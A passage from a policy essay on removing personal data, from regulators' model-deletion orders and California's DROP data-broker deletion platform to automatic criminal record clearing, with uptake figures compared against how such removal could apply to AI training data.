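The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered companies to delete models as well as data. In January 2021 the FTC accused Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, of using customers' photos to develop face recognition without proper consent, and of keeping the photos of people who had closed their accounts after promising to delete them. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the photos from closed accounts and any face recognition models it had developed with users' photos.

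The FTC had issued a similar order in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that harvested data from Facebook users. In 2022 it settled with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over an app that collected data from children without their parents' permission. WW had to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from it, and pay $1.5 million.

These orders avoid some of the difficulties of removing one person's data. The FTC didn't need to work out what each photograph had contributed to Everalbum's models, and the customers didn't need to know that the models existed. The company also lost what it had gained by breaking its promises. Solove considers this important because too few people request removal for their requests to strip a company of everything it has wrongly collected.

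But the method is hard to use on a general-purpose chatbot. An order to scrap Llama would also destroy what the model learned from lawful text and take the model away from people who rely on it, and it couldn't remove all the copies that people have downloaded. A regulator will probably hesitate to order this over one unlawful source. Still, the threat might make developers more careful about what they collect.

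### Private messages and AI agents

On 4 December 2026 the Irish regulator reported an agreement that combines a general rule with an opt-out. According to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), several global technology companies, which it didn't name, had planned to train models on data from private message services. They would have collected the data through AI agents, which are programs that can, for example, read and answer a user's email. After talks with the regulator, the companies committed not to do so.

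Solove and Viljoen worry about this problem. If a friend of Jana's connects an agent to his inbox, the agent can read everything Jana has written to him. He may have agreed to this, but she hasn't, and he can't consent for her. She probably doesn't know about it, so she can't object. A rule that keeps all private messages out of training protects both of them.

For other data, the regulator reminded people of their right to opt out of AI training. Several companies have promised not to train on health data and other sensitive categories, but talks are continuing, and the regulator says only that companies may not use such data unless they fully comply with the GDPR. Its statement doesn't mention what people type directly to a chatbot, so keeping Jana's questions about her medication out of training may still depend on Meta's objection form.

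So far these are commitments, and the regulator says it will work to ensure that companies keep them. The companies made them when they had only planned the training, which avoids the problem of removal and makes the commitments much more useful than they would have been after training.

### People who want their data kept

The Budapest High Court raised an objection to automatic removal that the CJEU never answered directly. Some people may want an organisation to keep their data, and a regulator that orders its erasure would be using their right against their wishes. This could have happened in the Újpest case, where the authority ordered the district to erase the data of people who were entitled to money but hadn't applied for it. The district could perhaps have used the data to tell them.

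The group that wants its data used for AI training is relatively small. noyb commissioned a survey of 1,000 Meta users in Germany, and 7% wanted Meta to use their data for AI. If the same share applied to all 274 million users that noyb counts in the EU, that would still be about 19 million people. Solove has also acknowledged that rules that bypass consent can become paternalistic.

Defenders of automatic removal can reply that deleting a copy from a training set leaves the original in place. The forum member who wanted strangers to find her post would no longer reach them through a chatbot, but the post would stay online. The loss is greater if a rule also deletes the original, as India's rule could with an old account.

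The law can also give people a right to opt out of removal. India's rule lets users keep their data by logging in. But someone who hasn't used a platform for three years may not see a warning within 48 hours, so a longer notice period or a recovery period after deletion would be better. Neither helps with scraped posts, because the company can't warn the people who wrote them. A forum could offer its members a setting that marks their posts as available for training, which would let the woman who wanted readers keep her post in the training data.

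### Useful and public records

An automatic rule could also remove information that other people need. If developers deleted everything that linked a named person to a crime or a bankruptcy, a chatbot would lose information about corrupt politicians as well as private citizens with old debts. The GDPR addresses this in Article 17(3), which lifts the duty to erase where the processing is necessary for freedom of expression and information, public health, legal claims or certain public tasks. It also exempts archives, research and statistics if erasure would make their aims impossible or seriously harder to achieve.

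These exceptions apply to automatic erasure as well as to requests, so the objection isn't a reason to reject the automatic approach. But someone has to decide which records they cover. With requests, a company considers one case at a time, often badly. An automatic rule needs a test that works for millions of records, and any test simple enough for a computer to apply will wrongly keep some records and wrongly delete others. AI developers may also claim that training is research.

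In the United States, the First Amendment limits what the law can make anyone remove. Newspapers can keep publishing a conviction after a court has sealed the record. Solove therefore puts more weight on the source of the information, and wants government bodies to consider the effects on privacy before they put court files and other records online. This helps with AI training because a scraper can't collect what the government never published.

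### When companies can change people's minds

*When Nudges Fail*, a 2013 article by the law professor Lauren Willis, raises a problem for all protective defaults. It examines a 2010 American rule that barred banks from charging fees for certain debit card and cash machine overdrafts unless the customer had opted in. The default was meant to protect customers from high fees, but banks had a strong financial interest in changing it and could reach their customers at every cash machine. Many customers opted in, particularly those who overdrew often.

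Meta has a similar interest and even more contact with its users. If the law required it to delete old posts before training but let people opt out of the deletion, it could ask them to opt out every time they opened Instagram, perhaps warning that they were about to lose a chance to have their culture represented in AI. Most users might soon agree, and Meta could then defend itself by pointing to their consent, which is Waldman's trap again. So a right to opt out of removal answers the objection about paternalism but strengthens this one.

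Lawmakers can reduce the problem without taking away people's choice. They could forbid repeated prompts, or have a regulator write and send the notice. For the most sensitive material they could allow no exceptions, as the Irish regulator seems to have done with private messages. This would override the wishes of a few people who don't mind, but messages usually involve someone else who might mind.

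Willis's argument applies much less to scraped data. A company that has only Jana's nickname can't prompt her to change a protective default, so the default would stay in place. Requests also work worst for scraped data, which makes the case for automatic removal strongest there. But the company has to be able to recognise the post as personal data, and software that looks for such posts makes mistakes.

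## The case for a single request that reaches many companies

A middle position still requires people to request removal, but only once, and a government website, a browser or an organisation then passes the request on to many companies. Supporters think uptake is low because people have to make so many requests, not because they have to ask at all.

The best test so far comes from California and concerns data brokers, companies that sell personal data about people with whom they have no direct relationship. Californians could already demand deletion under the CCPA, but they had to write to each broker separately. Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the state's Delete Act of 2023, called this "a practically impossible task for all but the most concerned consumers". The California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy) quotes him in its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), which explains its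 rules under the act. The CCPA's right also doesn't cover data that brokers get from somebody other than the person, which is most of what they collect.

Few Californians asked data brokers to delete their data. Of about 570 registered brokers, 145 reported receiving no deletion requests in 2024, and another 130 received fewer than 100, according to Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests* (2026). The low numbers don't prove that Californians didn't mind brokers having their data, because most of them had probably never heard of these companies.

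### How California's platform works

The Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) opened on 1 January 2026. It is free, and a request goes through five steps:

1. The person proves that they live in California. A separate state system checks their personal details or their account with login.gov, the federal sign-in service. DROP keeps only the result.
2. The person enters details that brokers can use to find them, such as their name, date of birth, ZIP code, email addresses and phone numbers. They can add the identification numbers of their phone, television or car.
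3. DROP turns these details into scrambled codes, a process called hashing, and puts the codes on lists. Since 1 August 2026, every registered broker has had to download the lists it needs at least once every 45 days.
4. The broker hashes its own records in the same way and looks for matching codes. When it finds one, it must delete what it holds about that person, including its own inferences about them, unless the data is exempt. It must also tell its contractors to delete the data.
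5. The broker reports the result for each request as deleted, opted out of sale, exempted or not found, and the person can look it up. The whole process can take up to 90 days, according to CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026).

People take eight minutes on average to make a request, and about 98% of those who try the residency check pass it, according to PPC Land's *California's DROP platform hits 242,000 sign-ups in its first 8 weeks* (2026).

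The details of the matching determine how much a request removes. CalPrivacy's *Data Broker Registration and Accessible Deletion Mechanism*, the text of the rules, describes how to combine several details into one code:

h( h(first name) ‖ h(last name) ‖ h(date of birth) ‖ h(ZIP code) )

Here h is the hash function and ‖ joins two codes end to end. Any difference in a name produces a completely different code, so brokers first have to put their records into a standard form, in which Björn O'Connor-López becomes "bjornoconnorlopez". If a broker has an old ZIP code for someone who has moved, this list will still not match them, and the broker will find them only if it also has their email address or phone number.

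Brokers that identify people only by a device are harder to reach. JD Supra's *Getting Ready to Use the DROP*, a law firm's guide, says failed matches will probably be common where a broker files its data under its own advertising codes. *Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) Update*, a presentation by two CalPrivacy officials (Rosemblat and Andrusov, 2026), reports that only a third of requests included a device or vehicle number by mid-July.

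Sometimes a code matches several people, such as when a family shares a phone number. The broker then deletes nothing but must stop selling the data of all of them, including those who made no request. If the broker finds no match, it must keep the list and check new data against it before selling that data. One request therefore also covers data that a broker acquires later, which addresses Solove's complaint that people have to repeat their requests as companies collect more data.

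Hashing gives people less protection than CalPrivacy's description implies. The agency says brokers learn whose records to delete only when there is a match. But there are at most ten billion ten-digit phone numbers, so a broker could hash all of them and see which are on the list. People mainly rely on the rule that forbids brokers from using the lists for any other purpose.

A broker that fails to delete data owes $200 per request per day, according to the text of the act on Counsel Stack, a legal database. Ignoring 1,000 valid requests for 30 days would cost it $6 million. Brokers that don't register also face a fine of $200 a day. Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers* describes a Virginia company that agreed to pay $36,400 for registering late. From 2028, an independent auditor must examine each broker every three years.

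### Sign-ups in the first eleven months

Californians had made more than 155,000 requests for data brokers to delete their personal data by late January 2026 (California Department of Technology, *California Gives Residents New Control Over Who Profits from Their Personal Data*, 2026). Sign-ups passed 300,000 by June (CalPrivacy, *Privacy Momentum Builds*, 2026) and 500,000 by late August (MLex, *Over 500,000 Californians seek to delete personal information from data brokers*, 2026). The latest figure, reported on 24 November, is more than 600,000 (Smalley, *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure*, 2026).

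The shares in the table assume about 39.4 million residents, 31 million of them adults.

| Date in 2026 | Sign-ups (at least) | Share of residents | Share of adults | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | 155,000 | 0.4% | 0.5% | California Department of Technology |
| 27 February | 242,000 | 0.6% | 0.8% | PPC Land |
| 2 June | 300,000 | 0.8% | 1.0% | CalPrivacy |
| 15 July | 345,000 | 0.9% | 1.1% | Rosemblat and Andrusov |
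| 7 August | 450,000 | 1.1% | 1.5% | White |
| 25 August | 500,000 | 1.3% | 1.6% | MLex |
| Early October | 550,000 | 1.4% | 1.8% | CalPrivacy |
| 24 November | 600,000 | 1.5% | 1.9% | Smalley |

Sign-ups rose from about 600 a day between late February and early June to about 4,600 a day between mid-July and 7 August, around the date when brokers had to start deleting. CalPrivacy had a one-off outreach budget of $7.9 million, but the contract was due to end in June, so the summer rise was probably due more to news coverage, or to the fact that a request now had an effect, than to paid advertising.

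DROP has clearly increased what one person's request can achieve. Its users have had more than 200 deletions each on average, or about 120 million in total, which is more than anyone would have requested by writing to each company. It is less clear that many more people now ask. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog found that 1% of Californians, which would be nearly 400,000 people, used the older right in its first year, when they had to contact each broker, according to the news article *The nation’s strictest privacy law just took effect, to data brokers’ chagrin*. That figure and the number of DROP users may not measure quite the same thing, but they suggest that the single request has increased the number of people who ask much less than the number of companies each person reaches.

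By early October, brokers had reported deleting data on 99% of DROP's users, and for 70% of users at least 100 brokers had done so. Almost everyone who tries DROP therefore has data to remove, which probably isn't true of Google search results. DROP's users may have more data in circulation than other people, but if most adult Californians are in some broker's records, uptake after eleven months is roughly 2%.

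The other 98% don't necessarily want their data deleted. Jason Bier, a lawyer at the broker Adstra, told Bloomberg Government that what regulators think consumers want differs from what they really want. But a CalPrivacy survey found that only 20% of consumers had heard of the agency. The sign-up figures don't distinguish people who know about DROP and don't care from people who have never heard of it, and they don't show who the users are.

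The deletions are also uncertain because the brokers report them themselves. Tobin (2026), in *The Fine Print*, a blog by the privacy app company Sirveil, points out that a reported deletion may cover a full profile or a single field. The Markup's *Californians can protect their personal data with one click* (2026) asked readers to help test whether brokers comply. CalPrivacy began formal work on the audit rules in November, so independent checks of the brokers' records are more than a year away.

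### What the platform does not reach

An AI developer that scrapes the web for its own training set and sells access to a chatbot probably doesn't count as a data broker under California law, because it doesn't sell the scraped data. A DROP request therefore wouldn't go to it.

DROP also excludes public records and data that a company collected directly from the person. If Jana lived in California, DROP would not affect her questions to Meta's chatbot, because she typed them into Meta's own service. It would affect her forum post only if a registered broker had a copy and could link it to her email address or another of her details.

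Deletion at a broker cuts off one source of future training data, since a broker can't sell a record it no longer has. But only the broker and its contractors have to delete the record. An AI developer that bought the record last year can keep it, and the models it has already trained stay as they are. Most of a chatbot's training text comes from the open web, so DROP probably removes little of it.

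Brokers do sell data to AI companies, though, and a 2025 law, SB 361, requires them to disclose in their annual registration whether they have sold data to or shared it with developers of generative AI in the past year. The penalty for wrong entries is $200 a day, according to CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026). The agency gives the example of a broker that collects people's locations through other companies' mobile apps and sells some of the data to a start-up building a chatbot. It asks whether the broker should list the start-up as an AI developer, but leaves the answer to the broker.

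Californians can learn from the disclosure that a particular broker sells data to AI developers, but not whether their own data was included. They would still have to contact the developer separately.

Legislators could require AI developers to join a platform like DROP. The matching would work well for customer databases but badly for free text. Jana could add her old nickname and the forum's address to her request. A developer could then find her posts if it had kept the usernames with them, but not if it had removed the usernames to protect people's privacy.

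### Browser signals

Global Privacy Control (GPC) is a setting in some browsers and browser extensions that lets users ask every site they visit not to sell or share their data. The user turns it on once, and it then adds the line "Sec-GPC: 1" to every request for a web page.

Businesses covered by California's privacy law already have to honour opt-out signals. The Opt Me Out Act (AB 566), signed in October 2025, requires browsers to offer a setting that sends these signals from January 2027. On 4 December 2026, CalPrivacy (2026) proposed rules that would expressly name Global Privacy Control (GPC) as a valid signal and make websites check for it before they load tracking software. The public can comment until 20 January 2027.

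A signal takes even less effort than DROP, and the user doesn't have to prove where they live. But it reaches only the sites a person visits with the browser that sends it, and people usually don't visit data brokers' sites. It also covers only future sale and sharing of data, so a site that receives it can keep its existing records and train its own AI on them.

Jana's signal would not reach a company that scrapes the forum, because the scraper connects to the forum's server, not her browser. Only the forum's operator could send the company a signal.

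### Authorised agents

Californians can also appoint someone to make requests for them. Permission Slip, an app from the non-profit Consumer Reports, works this way. The user chooses companies from a list, and Consumer Reports asks each one to delete the user's data or stop selling it.

An agent can send requests to any company the law covers, including AI developers, without waiting for the state to build a platform. It can also learn which forms work and which companies ignore requests. But each company still handles a separate request, and may ask for proof that the person authorised the agent or ask the person to confirm their identity. Someone who gets 20 such emails still has to do much of the work. DROP's rules avoid this by forbidding brokers to contact people to verify their requests.

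DROP also accepts agents, but only after the person has passed the residency check. A trade union or a patients' group could help its members with the rest of the process, but couldn't sign them all up from a membership list. The check prevents strangers from having someone's data deleted, but also keeps out people who would never start the process themselves. Organisations might matter more with AI developers, because large groups that coordinate their requests could put pressure on a company or change its model.

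### The Do Not Call Registry

A single-request system can attract far more people than DROP has. The US Federal Trade Commission opened the National Do Not Call Registry in June 2003. Anyone can register a phone number online or by calling from it, and telemarketers must regularly remove registered numbers from their call lists. Americans registered more than 50 million numbers in about three months, or roughly 17 for every 100 residents. The registry now has more than 250 million.

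Some people register several numbers, and the present total took more than 20 years to build up. Even so, DROP reached only 1.5 sign-ups per 100 residents in its first eleven months. There are good reasons for the difference:

- People notice telemarketing calls, often during dinner, and they notice when the calls stop. They can't see a broker selling their location or a developer training on their posts.
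- The registry needs only a phone number, while DROP checks where people live and asks for several personal details.
- A phone number identifies exactly what the telemarketer must leave alone, so a person doesn't have to wonder whether the request will find everything.

AI training resembles data brokerage much more than telemarketing in these respects. People rarely see a chatbot repeat something from their own posts, and they would notice no change after objecting. The Do Not Call Registry shows that a single request can work for a well-known nuisance, but expecting similar numbers for AI would be optimistic.

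The registry also exempts some calls, including those from political campaigns and charities, and fraudulent callers ignore it. DROP similarly misses brokers that never register, although the number of registered brokers rose from 459 in spring 2025 to 581 in June 2026, partly because CalPrivacy looked for unregistered ones.

### People who never make even one request

Critics of removal on request can point out that about 98% of adults have not used DROP, even though it is free, quick and well advertised. In the earlier invented example, removal on request needed at least 22 requests per 1,000 people to do better than automatic removal. DROP has been used by 19 in 1,000 adults, which would fall slightly short even if every user came from the group that minded most.

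Supporters of a single request can answer that DROP is less than a year old and that the state can still do much more to reach people. Drew Liebert, a member of CalPrivacy's board, said in February that even 10% of California's roughly 35 million internet users would mean about 3 million sign-ups. Liebert suggested telling people about DROP when they renew a vehicle registration or register to vote.

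That idea could go further than advertising. If the renewal form asked everyone whether they wanted brokers to delete their data, and required a yes or no, the state would learn who really doesn't mind, which neither an opt-out nor automatic removal can show. Because the state would ask the question, companies couldn't pester people to change their answers, as banks did with overdrafts.

A question on a form would still miss people who don't have a car and don't register to vote. Some brokers collect data on citizenship and immigration status, and the registry now shows which ones do. Immigrants without legal status may have the strongest reasons to want that data deleted, but they may also be the least willing to prove to a state system where they live, even though DROP doesn't keep the details.

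## What criminal record clearing shows about petitions and automation

Criminal records are a better test of uptake than DROP, because almost everyone who has one would be better off without it. Nearly 90% of American employers run criminal background checks on at least some staff, and a conviction can shut people out of hundreds of licensed occupations, according to an article by the law professors J.J. Prescott and Sonja Starr for the Cato Institute, a think tank. Most states let people petition for expungement or sealing. Since 2018 some have also passed Clean Slate laws, under which the state clears eligible records without a petition.

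### Michigan's petition system

Expungement is hard to study because it hides the records researchers need. Michigan agreed to share them without names, and Prescott and Starr (2019), in *Expungement of Criminal Convictions*, linked them to wage data from the state's unemployment insurance agency.

The simple eligibility rules helped. From 1983 to 2011, a person could petition only if they had exactly one conviction on a single charge, had waited five years since sentencing or release, and had no new conviction. Traffic offences, sex offences and felonies (serious crimes) with a possible life sentence didn't qualify. Someone with one violent felony could therefore be eligible, while someone with two petty misdemeanors (lesser crimes) was not.

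The study followed nearly 10,000 people with one eligible conviction, dating from January 1999 to May 2001. None had gone to prison or jail for it, and all had stayed free of convictions for five years. In their first five years of eligibility, 6.5% obtained an expungement. The data lacked some dates and all convictions in other states, but different assumptions about these gaps changed the result by no more than a percentage point or two. Prescott and Starr estimate that fewer than 12% of such people will ever obtain an expungement, and uptake seems even lower among people who served time. Each year, Michigan granted 2,000 to 3,000 expungements while its courts added about 300,000 convictions.

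Michigan's low uptake is not unusual. *America's Paper Prisons* (Chien, 2020) examined a range of American schemes that require a petition, including ones for shortening sentences, restoring the right to vote and clearing convictions, and found that fewer than 10% of eligible people received the relief. Chien also checked about 60,000 criminal histories against each state's rules for clearing charges that had not led to a conviction, and estimated that 20 to 30 million adults could clear at least part of their record but hadn't. The estimate is rough because most of these histories belonged to people looking for gig work, who may not resemble everyone with a record.

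### Why eligible people don't petition

Judges in Michigan could refuse a petition, but the state police estimated that about 75% of recent applications succeeded, so most of the gap arises before a petition reaches a judge. Prescott and Starr interviewed lawyers and campaigners, who said that many eligible people didn't know about the law or didn't know that they qualified. People who did know had to follow 11 instructions, several with more than one task. They had to get fingerprints and copies of their records, post documents, and go to a police station and a courthouse, sometimes more than once. The process cost about $100, plus travel and time off work. Some people were afraid of dealing with the police again or expected to fail.

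These are the impressions of professionals, who mostly meet people who have already decided to try. *The Expungement Process* (2025), by Edmonds, Prescott and colleagues, offers slightly more direct evidence about people who give up. It reports a survey of 1,439 clients of Project Clean Slate, a Detroit city office that handles petitions for residents. The office pays the $50 state fee, corrects errors in the state's records and represents people in court, and the city's police take fingerprints for free.

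Even with such an office, most of the gap remains, which suggests that cost and paperwork are not the only obstacles. By October 2024 the office had helped more than 12,000 people obtain an expungement, but an estimated 168,000 Detroiters were eligible. Of the 14,022 clients it invited to take the survey, about 7,800 were eligible to clear at least one conviction, and nearly half of those never filed a petition. Among those who never filed, the state later cleared the conviction automatically in about a tenth of cases, and the client had stopped answering in 91%.

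The survey asked 150 people who had abandoned a petition why they did so, and let them give several reasons:

| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| Was ineligible, or thought so | 51% |
| Was confused about the process | 35% |
| Didn't know what had happened to the application | 21% |
| Had problems with the state's record of their history | 18% |
| Worried about the cost | 16% |
| Worried that it would take too long | 9% |
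| Expected the state to clear the conviction automatically | 8% |
| Had more important things to do | 4% |

The last row is relevant to the argument that the small effort of asking screens out people who don't mind much. Hardly anyone surveyed in Detroit gave up because clearing their record mattered too little to them. The sample is small, though, and clients who ignored the office's emails probably ignored the survey too.

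### Who does petition

People who petition differ from those who don't, which affects what researchers can learn from them. In Prescott and Starr's data, women were more likely than men to obtain an expungement, and people with a felony were more likely than people with a misdemeanor. The felony result fits the screening argument, since a felony does more damage and gives a person more reason to petition. But uptake was low in every group, so most people with a felony didn't petition.

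On average, more than 13 years had passed since the Detroit clients' last conviction, although the longest waiting period for a petition is now seven years. Some had become eligible only when Michigan loosened its rules in 2020. When asked why they had applied at that time, 60% said they had recently learned about expungement, 53% said they had got help from the office, and only 16% said their waiting period had just ended. This suggests that information and help influenced the timing more than need did.

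Self-selection complicates the findings on crime. Prescott and Starr tracked more than 20,000 people after expungement. Within five years police had rearrested 7.1% of them and courts had convicted 4.2%, mostly of nonviolent misdemeanors. In a comparison covering 2009 and 2010, there were 4.7 arrests for every 100 recipients and 6.6 for every 100 adults in Michigan. The recipients had stayed out of trouble for at least five years and then completed a complicated application, so they were probably already low-risk. Prescott and Starr acknowledge this and expect higher rates if states clear more records. They argue that the rate matters less than whether clearing a record changes a given person's likelihood of offending. They think it reduces that likelihood, because unemployment and homelessness are associated with crime, but their data don't test this directly.

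### Does clearing a record raise wages?

The best-known result from Michigan is that a year after expungement, recipients' quarterly wages were about 23% higher than expected from their earlier work history and the state of the economy. Their chance of having any formal job was 13% higher, and their chance of earning at least $100 a week was about 23% higher. Most of the gain came from people who had been out of work or barely working.

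There are two reasons to doubt that expungement caused the gain. People may petition when they are most determined to find work, and that determination could explain the gain. They may also petition after losing a job, and people who have had bad luck tend to recover anyway. Prescott and Starr did find that people were especially likely to get an expungement soon after losing a job or taking a pay cut.

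Prescott and Starr give two replies. Wages rose when people received the expungement rather than when they applied, which was three to six months earlier on average. And people who applied as soon as the five years were up, and whose timing therefore had little to do with a recent job loss, gained almost as much. The second reply is good evidence against the bad-luck explanation but weaker evidence against the other one, since people who apply at the first opportunity may well be the most determined. The timing of the wage rise isn't decisive either, because someone who starts looking for work when they apply could easily find it a few months later. The Detroit survey supports their case a little, as only 7% of respondents applied because they had recently lost a job, but 31% gave at least one work-related reason for their timing.

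Amanda Agan, Andrew Garin and colleagues reached a much less encouraging result in their 2024 working paper, *Can You Erase the Mark of a Criminal Record?* They agree that a record does damage when a person first gets it. They estimate that employment falls by 13 to 26% after a felony conviction, 11% after a misdemeanor conviction, and 7 to 11% after charges that never lead to a conviction (cited in Chien 2025, *Clean Slate, Dirty Data*). But they found no average improvement in employment from laws that clear existing records, though work for gig platforms was an exception.

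Both results could be right, since a law that clears everyone's records also reaches people who aren't looking for work and people who never hear that their record was cleared. Petitioners know that their record is clear and often want a particular job or licence. Clearing may also come too late for many people. Someone who has spent ten years in casual work because of a conviction still has those years on their CV after the record is cleared.

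Agan and colleagues are the better guide for a state deciding whether to clear everyone's record, and multiplying Michigan's 23% by everyone who is eligible would be a mistake. Clearing can still matter to the people who get it. In Detroit, 67% of applicants said they wanted to remove a stain on their reputation, nearly as many as the 69% who hoped to get hired or promoted. A third wanted better access to housing, and 15% wanted to take a fuller part in their children's lives.

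### How automatic clearing works

According to Edmonds and colleagues, 19 states and the District of Columbia had passed laws by 2025 to clear at least some convictions automatically, and 27 states relied on petitions alone. Twelve states met the stricter criteria of the Clean Slate Initiative, a campaign group that wants such laws to cover arrests and misdemeanor convictions and recommends including at least one kind of felony. Chien counts around half of all states as having automatic clearing, including those whose laws cover only dismissed charges or cannabis offences.

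A typical system works in four steps:

1. Programmers translate the statute into conditions that a computer can check. In Michigan, for example, seven years must have passed for a misdemeanor and ten for a felony. The law clears at most two felonies and four of the more serious misdemeanors per person, and excludes assaults and crimes of dishonesty.
2. An agency applies these conditions to a central database. The Michigan State Police run the software there. In Pennsylvania the central office of the courts sends out a list of eligible cases every month.
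3. Officials test a batch and then run it. The first runs deal with old cases, and later ones pick up records as they reach the required age.
4. The agency tells the courts, police forces and other bodies that hold copies, and each of them has to find the same case in its own files. Michigan's trial courts use 20 different case management systems.

Background-check companies then have to pick up the change too. They buy or copy court data, and may hold older versions of it.

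Where automatic clearing works, it reaches far more people than petitions do. On 11 April 2023, Michigan cleared about 1.2 million convictions belonging to 850,000 people. At the earlier rate of 2,000 to 3,000 a year, petitions would have taken at least 400 years to clear that many, though the legislature had also widened eligibility since then. About 252,000 people were left with no public convictions, while nearly 600,000 still had others on their record. By June 2023, Pennsylvania had automatically cleared some 43 million records belonging to 1.2 million people.

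Automation may also change who benefits. Chien and colleagues estimated that automatic clearing in Illinois would reduce the gap between the shares of Black and white residents with a conviction by 31%. But it could widen racial disparities among people who already have records, because a law that clears only minor offences helps people with serious ones least. An analysis of California's law found that Black Californians were overrepresented among people who couldn't get a completely clean record.

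### Delays

A Clean Slate law can't clear records automatically until the state has built a system to do it. Delaware passed its law in 2021, and officials at first cleared about 20,000 cases by hand. On 1 June 2026 the state announced its first automated batch, according to Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Announces 64,000 Cases Cleared in Clean Slate Automation* (2026). The batch removed more than 64,000 cases from public background checks, over three times as many as the state processed in all of 2025.

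But the backlog was more than a million cases. So about five years after the law passed, Delaware had cleared roughly 8% of eligible cases, hardly better than the rate under Michigan's petition system. The first batch wasn't complete, because officials still had to notify the courts and other agencies with related records. The governor's office hoped to clear most of the backlog by August. In the meantime, thousands of people whose records the state should already have cleared automatically had to rely on requests again, and the state's public defenders had been working out whether they qualified for expungement.

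Other states have had similar trouble. Connecticut also passed its law in 2021, and by March 2024 about 13,600 of an expected 80,000 residents had benefited. The state blamed old technology and unanswered legal questions. People with more serious records were most likely to be left waiting. Connecticut hired a contractor in October 2024 to speed up the work. Utah, one of the first states to adopt automatic clearing, paused it in 2024 to deal with a backlog.

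### Records that the software misses

Chien used a private company's background checks to test how well automatic clearing works in practice. The national data contained about 200,000 checks from 2017 to mid-2018 and the first half of 2021, mostly on people applying for gig work. The audit covered five states with laws that automatically hide charges that didn't lead to a conviction: Connecticut, Nebraska, New York, Pennsylvania and South Carolina.

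On average, 2% of checks in these states showed a charge that the law should have hidden, compared with about 35% in similar states without such laws. Chien could also compare checks from before and after the law took effect in Pennsylvania, where the share showing such charges fell from 7.2% to 2.1%, and in Nebraska, where it fell from 16% to 5.3%. If the people checked in the two periods were broadly alike, 29% of the charges that should have been hidden were still visible in Pennsylvania (2.1 ÷ 7.2) and 33% in Nebraska (5.3 ÷ 16), so the laws had cleared about two-thirds of them or slightly more.

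This is ten times the uptake in Michigan, but it comes from the easiest kind of record to clear. Dismissed charges usually have no waiting period and few exceptions, while the rules for convictions are much longer. The data also came from a single company, and Chien could not detect records that a state had hidden by mistake.

To find out whether the states or the company were at fault, Chien rechecked 400 Pennsylvania court records that an earlier study had found on the courts' public website although the law required the state to hide them. The earlier study had found more than 100,000 such cases in four counties. In the summer of 2024, 48% of the 400 records were still on the website, so the state was responsible for some of the errors and often failed to correct them. The 48% is not an estimate of the share of all records that Pennsylvania misses, because the sample included only records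 it had already missed.

Part of the explanation is messy data. The software has to recognise the outcome of a case, but court clerks had entered "Dismisse", "nolle prosse" and dozens of other variants. The outcome is missing altogether for about 32% of arrests in state criminal history systems. A California study that Edmonds and colleagues cite found that 35% of cases had no recorded outcome and that 75% of people had at least one such case. Without a recorded outcome, a computer can't tell an acquittal from a conviction. South Carolina had the fewest errors in Chien's audit, possibly because it has only 16 judicial circuits and lets its lower courts clear their own records without waiting for a central order.

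Some rules depend on facts that aren't in the database. Nebraska doesn't hide charges for people who hold or are running for public office. Other states require people to have paid fines or victim compensation, and the payment data may be in a separate system. In Michigan, the state's record often doesn't show when a prison sentence or probation ended, so someone has to get papers from the court or the prison service to work out when the waiting period began.

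Other rules need judgement. Michigan's law lets a judge grant a petition if doing so is "consistent with the public welfare", which can't be programmed as a condition. States deal with this mainly by making the automatic route narrower. In Michigan, people can petition after three to seven years, but automatic clearing takes seven or ten. Almost all the states with automatic clearing have therefore kept petitions too, for people whose cases the software can't or isn't allowed to handle.

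### People who don't know that their record is clear

People who win a petition know their record was cleared, but people whose records are cleared automatically may never find out. They may go on admitting to the conviction in job interviews, or not apply for jobs at all. Michigan has no statewide system for telling people. In the Detroit survey, 31% of respondents didn't know whether the state had automatically cleared any of their convictions. In a survey of 800 people with records in Pennsylvania, Utah and Michigan, between 54% and 71% had never heard of their state's Clean Slate law. This lack of awareness might be one reason Agan and colleagues found so little effect on employment.

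Errors in automatic clearing are also easy to miss, because people who don't know that the state should have cleared their record won't complain when it hasn't. Chien therefore argues that individual lawsuits are a poor way to correct automatic systems, and recommends regular state audits, a simple complaints procedure and free access to one's own record. Some states have begun to do this. Minnesota's courts have to tell people at a hearing that they may qualify for automatic clearing, and Colorado has a website where people can check.

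### An example with 100,000 people

Suppose 100,000 people in a state are eligible to have their records cleared, and another 200,000 have records that don't qualify. Under a petition system with Michigan's uptake, 6,500 eligible people get their records cleared in five years. Judges and lawyers look at every case, so almost nobody who is ineligible gets a record cleared.

Now suppose the state clears records automatically and reaches 67% of the eligible people, as Chien's audit suggests it might. Suppose it also wrongly clears the records of 1% of the 200,000 ineligible people, or 2,000 people. The 1% and the 200,000 are both invented, because there is no good measurement of how often automatic systems clear the wrong records.

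| Design | Eligible people cleared | Eligible people missed | Ineligible people cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petition, after five years | 6,500 | 93,500 | Almost none |
| Automatic, reaching 67% | 67,000 | 33,000 | 2,000 |
| Automatic, but the rule covers only 60% of people who could petition | 40,200 | 59,800 | 2,000 |
| Automatic on paper, stuck at 8% as in Delaware in June 2026 | 8,000 | 92,000 | About 240 |

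Automation clears the records of 60,500 more eligible people, but also of 2,000 ineligible people. That is about 30 additional correct clearings for each wrong one, so the petition system is better only if wrongly clearing a record does more than 30 times as much harm as failing to clear one that qualifies. If the software wrongly cleared 10% of ineligible people, the ratio would be 3 to 1, and a cautious legislature might well prefer petitions. The comparison therefore depends heavily on the rate of wrong clearing, which Chien's audit could not measure.

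Clearing a record rarely destroys it, so wrong decisions are easier to correct than they look. The Michigan State Police keep a nonpublic copy, and a judge can still consider the conviction when sentencing the person for a new crime. Michigan courts can also restore an automatically cleared conviction if the person has made no real effort to pay compensation.

The state could let the 33,000 people whom the software missed file petitions. If 6.5% of them did, another 2,145 would get their records cleared. Fewer may file, though, because automation can lead people to assume that the state has already dealt with their case. In Detroit, 8% of the people who gave up had assumed this.

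### How far the comparison holds for AI

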